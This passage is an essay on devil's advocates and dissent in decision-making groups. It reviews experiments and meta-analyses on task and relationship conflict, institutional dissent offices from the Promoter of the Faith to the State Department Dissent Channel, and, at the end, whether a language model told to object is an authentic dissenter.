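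Dissent had a mixed effect on this willingness. Members who disagreed argued more one-sidedly for their own candidates, the opposite of the pattern in the 2006 experiment, but they judged the facts more evenly. Klocke attributes the one-sided arguing to his participants' stronger preferences, which they held because their facts pointed more clearly to one candidate. The group still heard several sides because someone argued for each candidate.

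### An advocate with no new facts

All these dissenters really preferred the candidate they argued for. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, instead tested an assigned devil's advocate. They believed theirs was the first study to do so in groups with unequally shared information. They used Stasser's murder mystery, in which members hold different clues. According to Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, Stasser had found that individuals were better than groups at solving it.

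Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely. This is good evidence that an appointed critic can help a group whose knowledge is spread among its members, and the study measured the decision itself, which Nemeth's experiments did not. But the researchers didn't observe what the advocates did, so nobody knows whether they brought out hidden clues or helped in some other way. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger.

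In the pilot case, an advocate might help the group without any special knowledge. Suppose that all three members prefer Candidate A, and the chairman asks one of them to argue against A. She now has a reason to mention the two weaknesses she knows, which she might otherwise have kept quiet about because she likes A. Each of the other members already knows a different two, so each now knows of 4 strengths and 4 weaknesses instead of 4 and 2. If they then mention their own, the whole group knows all six.

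However, this doesn't lead the group to C. Candidates B and D each still appear to have four strengths and two weaknesses, so the group will probably replace one poor choice with another. A counterplan in favour of B, as in dialectical inquiry, could have the same result. The advocate would do better to ask members what they know about each candidate that the others haven't heard. She holds only two of C's six hidden strengths, but the question could bring out all of them. Roberto says something similar in reply to a reader of his blog. In his other research, devil's advocates were more effective when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticized existing ideas.

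An advocate who argues only from facts that everyone has may add very little. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and found that only the amount of unshared information the groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions. An advocate could even do harm by repeating weaknesses that everyone already knows about. She also can't tell which of her facts are new to the others, so she should mention everything she knows, including what she thinks is obvious.

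The dissenters who were wrong in the 2006 experiment had no special knowledge either, and their groups seem to have benefited because the disagreement kept people talking. An appointed advocate could have the same effect if the group feels it must answer her, but nobody appears to have compared her with a real dissenter in the same hidden-profile task. A good experiment would give the pilot case to groups with a real dissenter, an advocate told to attack the favourite, an advocate told to ask about every candidate, or no critic.

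Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recognised that organisations would need substitutes for real disagreement, since a board can't change its members for each decision. Klocke lists several methods that have improved decisions in hidden-profile tasks. One is to have groups rank all the options instead of just choosing one, which worked face to face but not online. Others are to tell members who is the expert on what, and to give groups practice in criticism by having them discuss a proposal that almost everybody dislikes. Ranking makes particular sense in the pilot case, because a group that has to rank all four candidates has a reason to talk about C.

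None of these methods requires one member to spend the meeting attacking what colleagues want. That may be an advantage, because the groups with a devil's advocate in the murder mystery experiment also had more relationship conflict (personal friction, dislike or tension between members). Waddell and colleagues worried that the conflict could make the decision harder to carry out, and recommended devil's advocacy only for teams already used to constructive criticism.

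## Disagreement about the task and friction between people

The murder mystery groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions but got on worse. Researchers have long hoped that teams could make better decisions without the friction, so they usually measure two kinds of conflict separately. Task conflict is disagreement about the content of the work or decision, and relationship conflict is friction between people. Two accountants who disagree about the value of a warehouse have a task conflict. If one of them also thinks the other is a snob, they have a relationship conflict too.

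Most studies use a questionnaire that the management researcher Karen Jehn developed in the mid-1990s. It measures task conflict with questions such as "How often do people in your work group disagree about the work being done?" and relationship conflict with questions such as "How much friction is present in your work group?" Researchers then average the members' answers to get a team score.

Jehn's 1995 study of 105 work groups and management teams found that disagreement about the task harmed groups that did very routine work. In groups with non-routine work, which has no standard solution, it did no harm and sometimes helped. That makes sense, since a crew that packs boxes by a proven method gains little from debating it, while a team designing a new product might gain a lot. But task conflict and relationship conflict were both associated with lower satisfaction, less liking for other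 members and a weaker wish to stay in the group. Groups that encouraged open discussion of conflict had more relationship conflict and were no better at handling it.

Textbooks simplified this to the claim that task conflict mostly helps teams and relationship conflict hurts them. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) checked that claim against the studies done since 1994 and rejected it.

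### Three reviews of the evidence

De Dreu and Weingart found that teams with more task conflict performed worse, and that this link was about as strong as the one for relationship conflict. Later studies weakened that conclusion. In *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, De Wit (2013) reports a meta-analysis of 116 studies, done with Jehn and Lindred Greer, that found almost no average link between task conflict and performance. In *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, Yuan, Yin and Sun searched for studies up to January 2023 and found a small negative link.

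The table shows the average correlation with team performance, adjusted for measurement error. An observation is usually one team.

| | Task conflict | Relationship conflict |
|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart | −.23 (25 samples, 1,726 observations) | −.22 (24 samples, 1,808 observations) |
| De Wit | −.01 (95 samples, 7,201 observations) | −.16 (80 samples, 5,369 observations) |
| Yuan and colleagues | −.09 (211 samples, 17,667 observations) | −.28 (204 samples, 17,792 observations) |

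The average correlation of −.09 means that task conflict accounts for less than 1 percent of the differences in performance between teams. For relationship conflict, the average of −.28 comes to about 8 percent. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the true correlation for task conflict lies between −.48 and .30 in 80 percent of settings. If the true correlations are normally distributed, more task conflict goes with better performance in nearly four out of ten settings. Yuan's business school, UIC Business, publicised the results in *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, a title that claims more than these results show.

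The reviews disagree about which types of work task conflict harms most, so none of them is a reliable guide for managers. De Dreu and Weingart found that task conflict did least harm in routine production work (.04) and more in decision-making (−.20) and project teams (−.26), the opposite of what Jehn's study suggested. They argued that a little conflict makes people think, but that more uses up the attention that complex work needs. De Wit adjusted for other features of the studies and found that the type of task made no difference. Yuan and colleagues found the most harm in production and service work, which fits Jehn's result.

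The results also depend on how performance is measured. In de Wit's analysis, task conflict looked better in studies that measured decision quality or financial results than in studies of overall performance. Yuan and colleagues found a correlation of −.21 between task conflict and teams' general effectiveness, across 99 samples, but .19 for decision quality. The second figure comes from only eight samples, and its confidence interval runs from −.29 to .67, so the real effect could be negative.

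De Wit also found a slightly positive correlation in top management teams (.09) and a negative one in lower-level teams (−.21). Senior teams may have more open-ended problems to argue about, or more practice at arguing. Yuan and colleagues, who included more studies, found no reliable difference between the two kinds of team.

The result that has held up in all three reviews is that task conflict does more harm where teams with a lot of it also tend to have a lot of relationship conflict. De Dreu and Weingart found an average correlation between task conflict and performance of −.35 in studies where the two kinds of conflict were closely linked and −.10 where they weren't. Yuan and colleagues' estimates imply a correlation of about .07 if the two kinds are unrelated, which is not reliably above zero, and about −.25 if they correlate at .8. Keeping arguments impersonal therefore seems to remove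 most of the harm, but it doesn't guarantee a benefit.

### How a disagreement turns personal

Disagreement about the task and friction between people usually occur together. Their average correlation in De Dreu and Weingart's review was a little over .5. One reason is that people can mistake a disagreement about the task for a personal one. Suppose an engineer questions a colleague's cost estimate. The colleague may take this as a question about the estimate or as a judgement of his competence, and de Wit notes that people who take such questions personally become dissatisfied with the group. If the colleague then answers sharply, the engineer has a real reason to feel insulted.

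Trust affects whether people take disagreement about the task personally, because they give the benefit of the doubt to colleagues with a record of dealing fairly. Tony Simons and Randall Peterson found in 2000 that task and relationship conflict were closely linked in teams whose members distrusted one another, and much less so in teams with high trust.

Jabaley, Brummell and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict in intensive care units*, describe a longer route from disagreement to personal conflict. Doctors and nurses may begin by disagreeing about whether a treatment can still help a patient, then argue about who gets to decide, and then about whether the other side cares about the patient at all. By then, each side mistrusts everything the other does, and returning to the medical question doesn't help until somebody has repaired the relationship. Jabaley and colleagues acknowledge that nobody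 has validated this framework in intensive care, and the steps don't always come in that order. But it suggests that unclear rules about who decides can turn an ordinary disagreement into a personal one.

In experiments that Peter Carnevale and Tahira Probst published in 1998, people who expected a cooperative negotiation thought more flexibly and solved problems more creatively than people who expected no conflict. People who expected a hostile negotiation did much worse on both.

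Disagreement without hostility can also help people judge evidence more fairly. In *The Value of Task Conflict to Group Decisions*, Boyle, Hanlon and Russo (2012) had groups of four choose between two business investments. They created task conflict in some groups by giving members a preference for one investment or the other beforehand. These groups were the least biased towards the leading option when they evaluated new information, followed by individuals working alone, and then by groups without the conflict. The bias was close to zero until a group agreed, and then rose steadily. If that is typical, the benefit lasts only while a group disagrees.

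Personal friction seems to reverse the effect. In two experiments published in 2013, de Wit, Jehn and Daan Scheepers found that people who disagreed about a decision held more firmly to a poor first choice if there was also relationship conflict, apparently because they were more biased towards information that supported that choice. A critic appointed to correct this bias may therefore produce it if she annoys the group.

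### Whether the conflict came first

The meta-analyses can't show that conflict caused the poor performance, because the studies they combine measured conflict without creating it. Suppose a sales team misses its targets, its members blame one another and argue, and a researcher then asks them how much they disagree. The team will score high on conflict and low on performance, although the failure caused the conflict. De Dreu and Weingart raised this possibility and thought that conflict and poor performance probably cause each other. Something else, such as a bad manager, could also cause both.

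Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is real. Their figures imply an average correlation between task conflict and performance of about −.17 in studies that measured both at the same time, and about −.03, which could easily be zero, in studies that measured performance later. The correlation was also more negative when members rated their own team's performance (about −.26) than when the figures came from somebody else (about −.08), which may be because unhappy people give their team bad marks for everything. When Yuan and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies, the timing no longer mattered, but who did the rating still did.

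The wording of the questions may matter as well. Jehn's items are mostly about conflicts and disagreements, while a newer questionnaire by Kristin Behfar and colleagues is about debates and discussions. A team that argued hard, settled the matter and enjoyed it might report plenty of debate and very little conflict. Studies that used the newer questionnaire found a more positive link with performance, though this difference also disappeared after adjustment.

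This helps to reconcile the surveys with the experiments on real dissent. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' pilot committees, for example, dissent was a difference in members' initial preferences, not a feeling of conflict reported on a questionnaire. Starting with different opinions can help a decision even if feeling at odds with one's colleagues usually accompanies a bad one.

### Teams in which only a few members see the conflict

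A team's average rating of task conflict can hide differences between its members. If five members rate the conflict from 1 to 5 and all answer 2, the average is 2. If three answer 1, one answers 2 and one answers 5, the average is still 2, but one member has noticed a serious disagreement that the others have missed or don't think important. *Skewed Task Conflicts in Teams* (Sinha, Janardhanan and colleagues, 2016) calls this pattern positively skewed task conflict. In negatively skewed conflict, most members see a lot of disagreement and a few see little.

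They first tested the idea with 571 postgraduate students at a leading business school in India, randomly divided into 120 teams of four or five. Each team ran a company in a computer game for four rounds, discussing its decisions face to face for up to 160 minutes a round. Teams with positively skewed conflict performed better, even after the researchers accounted for the average level of conflict and how much members' ratings of it differed. The second study covered work teams at a multinational financial company in the Netherlands, 41 of them according to MacBride (2015). Supervisors gave higher ratings to teams with this pattern. The researchers attributed the link to what they call reflective communication, in which members share ideas openly and think them over.

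Sinha and colleagues explain that a member who is nearly alone in seeing a problem has little power, so she raises it tactfully. The others don't feel they are in a fight and can consider what she says. MacBride gives the example of someone at a start-up who remembers from an earlier company that coding a website in a certain way causes trouble later. She asks a few careful questions, the team changes its plan, and her colleagues may not even remember a disagreement.

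Greer, who also worked on this research, told MacBride that teams need a constructive and careful devil's advocate, which goes beyond what the studies tested. Nobody in them had the job of criticising, and the researchers distinguish skewed conflict from minority dissent because the few members who see a disagreement may have kept quiet about it. They measured how much conflict members perceived and proposed tactful objection to explain the result, but did not observe it.

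The timing is also a problem, because the students rated their team's conflict during the third round, after seeing their results from the first two. In a team that was doing well, most members may have felt relaxed, and only one habitual worrier may have noticed any tension.

Other research gives the idea some support. Shah and colleagues studied how conflicts start in a paper in Administrative Science Quarterly. According to a summary by Davey, who writes about teamwork, task conflict that began with one person or a pair predicted better performance across several studies. Davey adds that this applied to principled dissenters, not to "bad apples" whose behaviour regularly disrupts the group.

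Yuan and colleagues' review complicates the advice. Relationship conflict did less harm in studies where members agreed about how much of it there was, so they suggest that managers bring such conflicts into the open. Agreement about the amount of task conflict made no reliable difference. Perhaps it matters more that a team notices personal conflicts than disagreements about the task.

### What dissent costs the dissenter

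In the best-known experiment on disliking dissenters, Stanley Schachter (1951) had groups of students discuss what should happen to a juvenile delinquent. Each group included three confederates. One agreed with the majority, one disagreed at first and then changed his mind, and one disagreed to the end. Members liked the persistent dissenter least and tended to nominate him for the dullest committee work. They did not hold the early disagreement against the one who changed his mind. This complicates Nemeth's advice, because the persistence that makes a dissenter useful also makes people dislike him.

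Jeremy Jamieson and colleagues reported in 2014 that people assigned to give others negative feedback felt a threat to their self-esteem and sense of belonging, according to Popular Science. The people they criticised fared even worse and felt bullied. Assigned critics may respond to the threat they feel by softening their objections, which would help explain why devil's advocates in real meetings often argue weakly.

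These consequences probably keep people quiet. Jabaley and colleagues write that intensive care staff often fail to speak up, and that doctors consistently rate collaboration with nurses more highly than nurses do. The people with the most authority may therefore be the last to learn that anyone disagrees. When a team looks calm, a survey can't show which members agree and which have decided that objecting isn't worth it.

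### Taking the blame off the critic

The best argument for assigning the role is that the group should get task conflict without much relationship conflict. If the chairman has publicly asked a member to find fault with the plan, her colleagues have no reason to think that she dislikes them or wants to look clever. She is also safer, because she can say that the chairman asked her to criticize. A junior employee with a genuine worry might be glad of that excuse.

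De Dreu and Weingart thought task conflict might stay fairly constructive when a devil's advocate introduces it, citing Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis. But Schwenk compared the quality of decisions, often made by people who worked alone and so had no critic to resent.

The evidence from groups that met in person is less encouraging. The murder mystery groups had more friction with an advocate than without one, and structured debate has sometimes left members less satisfied with their group. Assigning the role clearly doesn't remove the friction, but it might cause less than a sincere dissenter would. The murder mystery study did not include a sincere dissenter for comparison.

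Jamieson's study doesn't settle the question either. The role can take the blame off a critic only if the people she criticises know she was assigned it, and Popular Science doesn't report whether they knew. The study does show that a critic may feel exposed even when the criticism wasn't her idea.

Any protection may also weaken the objection. Colleagues who don't hold an objection against the person who made it may not take it very seriously either, as seems to have happened with George Ball's warnings about Vietnam. An anonymous note or an AI system that raises the objection would protect the doubter in a similar way and could have the same drawback.

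Groups may be able to reduce this friction by changing how they argue, as they did with Simko's variation on dialectical inquiry. Jabaley and colleagues recommend asking everyone for dissenting views during ward rounds as well as naming a devil's advocate. Groups could also rotate the role. Members who expect to be the critic later have a reason to treat the current one kindly, though none of these studies tested whether they do.

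## Permanent offices of dissent in the church, intelligence services and government

Some institutions have made the critic's role a permanent job, and others have given all their staff a fixed way to object. Most did so after a disaster. The evidence on these offices is much weaker than the experimental evidence, because each is a single case with no control group, and much of what outsiders know comes from people who ran an office or lost an argument in one. But an experiment lasts an hour or two, and some of these offices have lasted for decades, so they can at least suggest what happens to dissenters once everyone is used to them.

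### The Promoter of the Faith

The original devil's advocate was a lawyer in the Catholic Church whose official title was Promoter of the Faith. The promoter's job was to find every reason not to canonise a candidate (declare them a saint), because the Church doesn't expect to reverse that decision. Such an official took part in a canonisation as early as the reign of Pope Leo X (1513–1521), and Pope Sixtus V made the post permanent in 1587.

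Before 1983, the promoter of the faith, or devil's advocate, drafted questions for the witnesses. A lawyer for the candidate then wrote the case for sainthood, and the promoter replied with written objections. He might argue that a supposed miracle had an ordinary medical explanation, or that the candidate had been vain. The lawyer had to answer in writing, and the cardinals and their advisers read both sides before voting. A case usually went through several rounds before the pope decided.

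The promoter could see the whole file, and a case could not go forward until somebody had answered his objections. He took little personal risk, since everyone knew the Church paid him to object. Prospero Lambertini, who held the post for about twenty years, became Pope Benedict XIV in 1740.

Pope John Paul II replaced this contest in 1983 with something closer to a historical investigation, in which nobody has the job of arguing against the candidate throughout. An official called a relator now supervises a study of the candidate's life, which is supposed to include the unfavourable evidence. In the diocese, a "promoter of justice" checks the inquiry for accuracy. The title of Promoter of the Faith survives, but its holder, also known as the Prelate Theologian, now chairs the theologians who vote on the case and reports on their discussion.

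The Church can still call on outside critics. Before John Paul II beatified Mother Teresa in 2003 (beatification is the last stage before sainthood), Church officials interviewed the journalist Christopher Hitchens, an atheist who had written a hostile book about her. Hitchens was an authentic dissenter, since nobody had assigned him his opinion. But he was only a witness, and had much less power than the devil's advocate had before the reform. He had no right to go through the file or to make her supporters answer him.

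People often blame the weaker office for the rise in canonisations. John Paul II canonised 482 people, more than all the popes of the previous four centuries put together. The timing fits, but there are several other explanations:

- The 1983 reform made other changes at the same time. The number of miracles normally required fell from four to two, and local bishops gained control of the first inquiry. A diocese can now open a case five years after a death, whereas Rome used to wait fifty years before judging a candidate's virtues.
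- John Paul II wanted more saints, and from more countries. He might have canonised many more people under the old rules too, and his wish for more saints may have been one reason for changing them.
- Many of the new saints came in large groups. Three ceremonies, for martyrs from Korea, Vietnam and China, account for 103, 117 and 120 of them, or 340 of the 482.

The third explanation weakens the claim most. Earlier popes had beatified almost all of those martyrs before the reform, so their cases had already passed the old promoter. The weaker office could at most have eased their last step to sainthood. It may have made more difference to the other 142, but the reform changed too much at once for anyone to isolate the effect of weakening the office. A better test would compare the proportions of cases that Rome rejected before and after 1983, among candidates with similar evidence. Even that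 wouldn't show whether the old decisions were better, because no one can independently check who is a saint.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli intelligence had seen their troops gathering, but senior officers held to a theory, the *conceptzia*, that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israel's airfields. The Agranat Commission investigated the failure, and on its recommendation the army set up a unit to test competing explanations of the same intelligence, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later*. The unit's name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

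Fifty years later, the unit's head warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings were letters to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. Israel was again unprepared when Hamas attacked.

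The head of the unit evidently had direct access to the people in charge and was free to contradict them. But the unit had shrunk to a handful of people and had no power to make officials act. The Cipher Brief argues that senior officials treated their beliefs about Hamas as an article of faith.

Whether officials ignored a good warning, though, depends partly on how often the unit had warned of attacks that never came. Suppose such a unit challenges the main assessment once a month, and the assessment is dangerously wrong once in ten years. Even if the unit never misses a real danger, only one of its 120 challenges will be right, and an official who ignores them all will be right 119 times. A warning that Hamas "could soon" start a confrontation is also too vague for a general to know where to send troops. Still, checking a challenge takes little effort, and missing the one that is right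 can do enormous harm. Officials could have responded by moving a few units or looking again at one piece of evidence, without accepting the whole argument.

### The CIA's Red Cell

The CIA's director, George Tenet, created the Red Cell the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Clement in the agency's own journal. The CyberWire's *The Red Cell* gives the date as 13 September. According to an account on the blog Isegoria, Tenet gave the instruction on the evening of the 12th and Jami Miscik, a senior CIA official, formed the group with two senior analysts the next morning, which explains the difference. Tenet told them, "Tell me things others don't," and asked them to make senior officials uncomfortable.

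The Red Cell first worked on terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects. It questions assumptions, offers alternative readings of events and imagines unlikely scenarios. It has been semi-independent within the agency, and some analysts from elsewhere in the intelligence services have joined it before returning to their ordinary work.

Rotation should give analysts less time to become known as people who always disagree, and they may take the habit of questioning assumptions back to their old offices. But someone who must return to a department next year may not want to embarrass it now. A permanent critic can build up expertise and doesn't need to please a future boss, but colleagues learn to expect the objections. None of the public accounts shows which effect is larger.

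Clement, giving a view from inside the CIA, says that the Red Cell played an important role and was still working at the time of writing. Only someone with access to secret papers could find out whether its memos changed any decision. The Red Cell's survival shows that successive directors found it worth keeping, but they might have kept it because it improved their thinking or because it looked good.

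### Team B

Analysts in the Red Cell are told to think differently, whereas in 1976 the US government tried giving people who already disagreed with its analysts access to the same secret intelligence. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, believed the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. It wanted a "competitive analysis" of the National Intelligence Estimates, which set out the agencies' joint judgement. The CIA's director, William Colby, put the board off in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed the next year.

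The main public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). There were three B Teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives, and each had access to the agencies' data. They worked separately from the official analysts and then met them in three formal confrontations. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team on objectives. The record of its first meeting, the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), lists Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham among those present.

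The two technical teams worked well. Both sides made concessions, and the Senate committee thought these teams had contributed constructively. The argument over Soviet objectives was less productive. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents, and the opposing team spent much of its time attacking old estimates, although its task was to produce alternatives to the current one. Details then leaked to the press in a garbled, one-sided form.

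The committee's most serious criticism was that the board and the CIA had chosen team members from only one part of the range of opinion, so the outcome was "predetermined". Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates gloomier. He pointed out that the agencies already had the right to record dissent within an estimate, and thought the outsiders had intimidated analysts with more balanced views.

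Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it was reasonable to pick people who disagreed with them. He thought a competing team should force committees out of comfortable lines of argument. Senator Malcolm Wallop added that dissenting views had until recently been confined to small footnotes. He also objected that the committee had declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union, arguing that nobody could judge the quality of either side's work without doing so.

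Moynihan has a point, because a panel chosen to represent every opinion may just reproduce the compromise it is supposed to test. But whoever chooses the dissenters also decides which way they will dissent, and the board asked only whether the Soviet threat was worse than the agencies thought. A second team of people who thought the threat was smaller would have met the committee's objection without requiring either team to be balanced.

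The agencies' own staff also reviewed the team's work, in a draft memorandum listed as the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). They found that the team's alternative view was "asserted, not documented", but they upheld much of its criticism. They agreed that analysts had paid too little attention to Soviet military writings in their estimates, and had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders, like American ones, would settle for rough equality in missiles. They rejected the charge that analysts had played down the threat to please policymakers.

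Later judgements of the team have been harsher. The historian Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the online encyclopaedia article *Team B*, wrote after the records became public that virtually all the team's criticisms had proved wrong. He was judging the team against what later became known about Soviet forces, while the staff reviewers were mostly judging the reasoning behind the estimates. A critic can find real weaknesses in an argument and still have a worse answer. Nemeth thinks dissenters help even when they are wrong, but a government should worry about wrong dissent, because readers of the team's leaked conclusions could take them as findings.

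### George Ball and the tolerated dissenter

George Ball, a State Department official, became his colleagues' devil's advocate on Vietnam, though he held no office of dissent. His case shows how a group can give a real dissenter something like a permanent role.

According to *Account of an Unlikely Return*, Ball objected to the war in front of President Kennedy in November 1961 but did not do so again in the 25 meetings on Vietnam he then attended with him, because he feared becoming isolated. In the autumn of 1964, under President Johnson, he wrote a memorandum of about 75 pages that challenged every assumption behind the Vietnam policy. He dictated it at home, at three or four in the morning, because he could not use his staff. In a 1971 interview that the diplomatic history archive ADST has republished, Ball recalled that Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, treated the memorandum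 "like a poisonous snake".

The interview shows that Johnson took Ball more seriously than Thomson's account suggests. Ball says that Johnson read the first memorandum twice. After that, Ball wrote to him every few weeks, and Johnson called meetings at which he challenged Ball on particular pages from memory. Two or three times, Johnson told the others that Ball was right and that he would not approve the latest proposal, but he approved it a couple of weeks later. In the LBJ Library's *George Ball* (1971), Ball also describes a meeting on 21 April 1965 at which he argued strongly against sending more troops. On 1 July he sent Johnson a plan for a negotiated way out. Three weeks later, Johnson raised the commitment from fewer than ten battalions to 44.

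Ball thought he had slowed the process, and he may have, but he was judging his own influence. He said his memoranda had never made the others reconsider their basic premises. McNamara's standard reply was to ask what Ball proposed to do instead. Ball would say they should cut their losses and get out, which nobody considered acceptable.

As Thomson saw it, these hearings reassured Ball's colleagues that they had weighed the case against the war. Thomson enjoyed being accepted as a doubter when a White House superior called him his "favorite dove". He adds that dissenters feared losing their "effectiveness", meaning the reputation and connections that gave them influence. They saved their objections for a more important occasion, and they could always find one later.

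The White House used staff who doubted the war to deal with its critics. Thomson and a colleague who also had misgivings spent much of their time answering these critics, because they seemed best able to calm them. Their orders were to keep clergymen, academics and peace campaigners away from busy policymakers.

The reassurance Thomson describes is hard to detect from outside, because a president who listens and disagrees looks the same as one who listens to feel better about disagreeing. An experiment could test for it by measuring whether groups feel more confident in a plan after politely hearing out a dissenter than after hearing no dissent.

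### The Dissent Channel

Vietnam also led the State Department to create a formal outlet for real objections. A group of diplomats signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia. When it leaked, President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that he fire the signers, according to Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*. The department kept them on, and in February 1971 it gave officers the right to submit a dissenting statement without penalty.

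That rule did not require anyone to act on a dissent, and the chairperson of the Open Forum, a group of younger officers, objected. In April 1972 the department formally created the Dissent Channel and put its Policy Planning Staff in charge of handling the messages.

The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State’s “Dissent Channel”* (2017) sets out the rules for the channel, which was open to any US citizen working for the State Department or USAID, the foreign aid agency. Messages went to the Secretary of State and a few other senior people. The planning staff had two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 to send a proper reply. The State Department's *U.S. Department of State Foreign Affairs Manual Volume 2* (1998) limited the channel to foreign policy and made anyone who retaliated or revealed the writer's name subject to disciplinary action.

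The channel therefore has no devil's advocate. People use it because they disagree, usually after trying to win the argument elsewhere, so their objections are authentic but rare. Berndt and Holzer count 404 messages in the department's files from 1972 to 2017, an average of almost nine a year, with a record of 33 in 1977.

Few of the messages seem to have changed policy. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the administration had changed its position after messages about Iraq in 2003 and 2004, Syria in 2016 or the travel ban in 2017, though nearly 1,000 diplomats reportedly endorsed the message opposing the ban. Some people, however, credit a 1992 message on Bosnia with helping to bring about the Dayton peace accords three years later. That message leaked, so public pressure may have had more effect than the channel itself. The messages on Syria and the travel ban also leaked,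 but with no apparent effect on policy.

Berndt and Holzer think counting reversals misses most of the benefit. They say dissents have prompted reviews, adjusted policies and influenced how leaders saw the same problem years later. This is plausible, but Holzer used to oversee the channel, and many of the messages they have in mind are secret. A better reason to be cautious about the low success rate is that people turn to the channel after losing everywhere else. It therefore receives the hardest cases, and even a very good procedure would fail most of the time.

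Protection for dissenters has also been uneven. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, backed a telegram condemning American silence over killings by the Pakistani army, and the Nixon administration recalled him to Washington. The channel did not yet have proper rules. But POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a later review of dissent channels at six US agencies, found that many employees considered them a waste of time and feared retaliation, although some who had used them reported no retaliation.

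The channel remained open in 2025 and 2026, but with less support from senior officials. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Diplomats in Dissent Cable to Rubio Protest USAID Dismantling* reported that hundreds of diplomats used it in March 2025 to protest against the dismantling of USAID. The diplomats' professional association gave ten of the officers behind the message an award for constructive dissent. One of the winners told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the message existed.

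By December 2025, training for new staff no longer mentioned the channel, according to AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*, which summarises a New York Times report. The president of the diplomats' association said that officials were censoring their own advice. The State Department has not abolished the channel, though. Its *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), revised that September, still lists it as a way for employees to express their views internally.

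### How the designs differ

The table compares the arrangements by whether critics really disagree, how long they serve, and how the people in charge must respond to their objections.

| | Assigned or real dissent | Who dissents | What must follow an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter of the Faith, before 1983 | Assigned | One official in a permanent post | The candidate's lawyer answers in writing before any vote |
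| Israeli devil's advocate unit | Assigned | A small permanent unit | No known duty to answer |
| CIA Red Cell | Assigned | A permanent unit, with some staff on rotation | No known duty to answer |
| Team B | Real | Outsiders chosen for one exercise | Official analysts debate the team in person |
| Dissent Channel | Real | Any employee who objects | The planning staff replies within a set time |
| George Ball | Real | One senior official, until 1966 | Nothing, though Johnson chose to discuss his memoranda |

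In the laboratory comparisons, real dissenters did better than assigned ones. The permanent offices don't obviously follow that pattern, perhaps because power matters more in an institution than in a forty-minute discussion. The promoter of the faith could hold up a case even though he was assigned to criticize it, while the diplomats who sincerely protested over Syria could only wait for a written reply.

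The planning staff can also meet its duty to reply to a message without anybody reopening the decision. In the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, an experienced State Department official said he didn't read cables from embassies when he was busy. He said that what counted was a memo written in Washington that made a policymaker tick yes or no. The promoter's objections were more like that memo, because the cardinals had them when they voted.

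Giving the critic this kind of power slows decisions. Sainthood cases could last for decades with little harm, since the candidate had already died. But a general deciding whether to reinforce a border, or a president in a crisis, can't wait for several rounds of written argument.

### How an office turns into ritual

An office of dissent has become a ritual when people still listen to its objections but nobody expects them to affect decisions. This can happen without anyone intending it. A disaster persuades leaders to create the office, and at first they pay attention. But most of its objections turn out to be wrong or come too late, so leaders get used to hearing them and not acting on them. The critics notice, and those who want to keep their access to leaders choose milder objections. Ambitious people look for other jobs. Eventually the office has few staff and little influence, but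 leaders can still use it to say that they have heard the other side.

Parts of this story appear in several of the cases, though no single case proves it. The Israeli unit had shrunk to a handful of people. The State Department stopped telling new staff about its dissent channel. Johnson reportedly used to greet Bill Moyers, an aide who opposed the bombing of North Vietnam, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." The greeting sounds affectionate, and it makes his next objection easy to predict.

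The ritual may sometimes be useful to leaders from the start. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2011), the Nixon administration exaggerated to reporters how much influence the Dissent Channel gave ordinary diplomats. Hannah Gurman, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2017), argues that the channel let the State Department officially encourage dissent while removing its most serious threat, that diplomats would denounce the policy in public. The department's first instructions, in November 1971, did stress that dissent should stay in-house, at least at first. But confidentiality also protects the writer and lets a Secretary of State change course without seeming to give in.

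An office of dissent may lose most arguments because its dissenters are wrong, so losing doesn't show that the office is only a ritual. Officials' actions after each objection would be more informative, such as whether they ordered a new check, changed part of the plan or only wrote back. The State Department has declassified many older Dissent Channel messages and the replies to them. Historians could code those replies and compare them with the department's responses to ordinary memos on the same subjects. That comparison would be closer to a controlled test than anything available now.

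## Whether a language model told to disagree is an authentic dissenter

Groups can now give the critic's job to a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can read a plan and write objections to it. A model has no career to protect and never tires, so it might avoid some of the pressures that weakened people assigned to dissent. But people in Nemeth's experiments thought more widely when they faced a critic who seemed to mean the objections, and it isn't obvious that a model can mean what it says.

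The answer depends on how the objection came about, and four cases need separate answers:

- Someone has told the model to object, whatever its own assessment of the plan.
- The model has assessed the plan and disagrees with it.
- The model is passing on a real member's objection.
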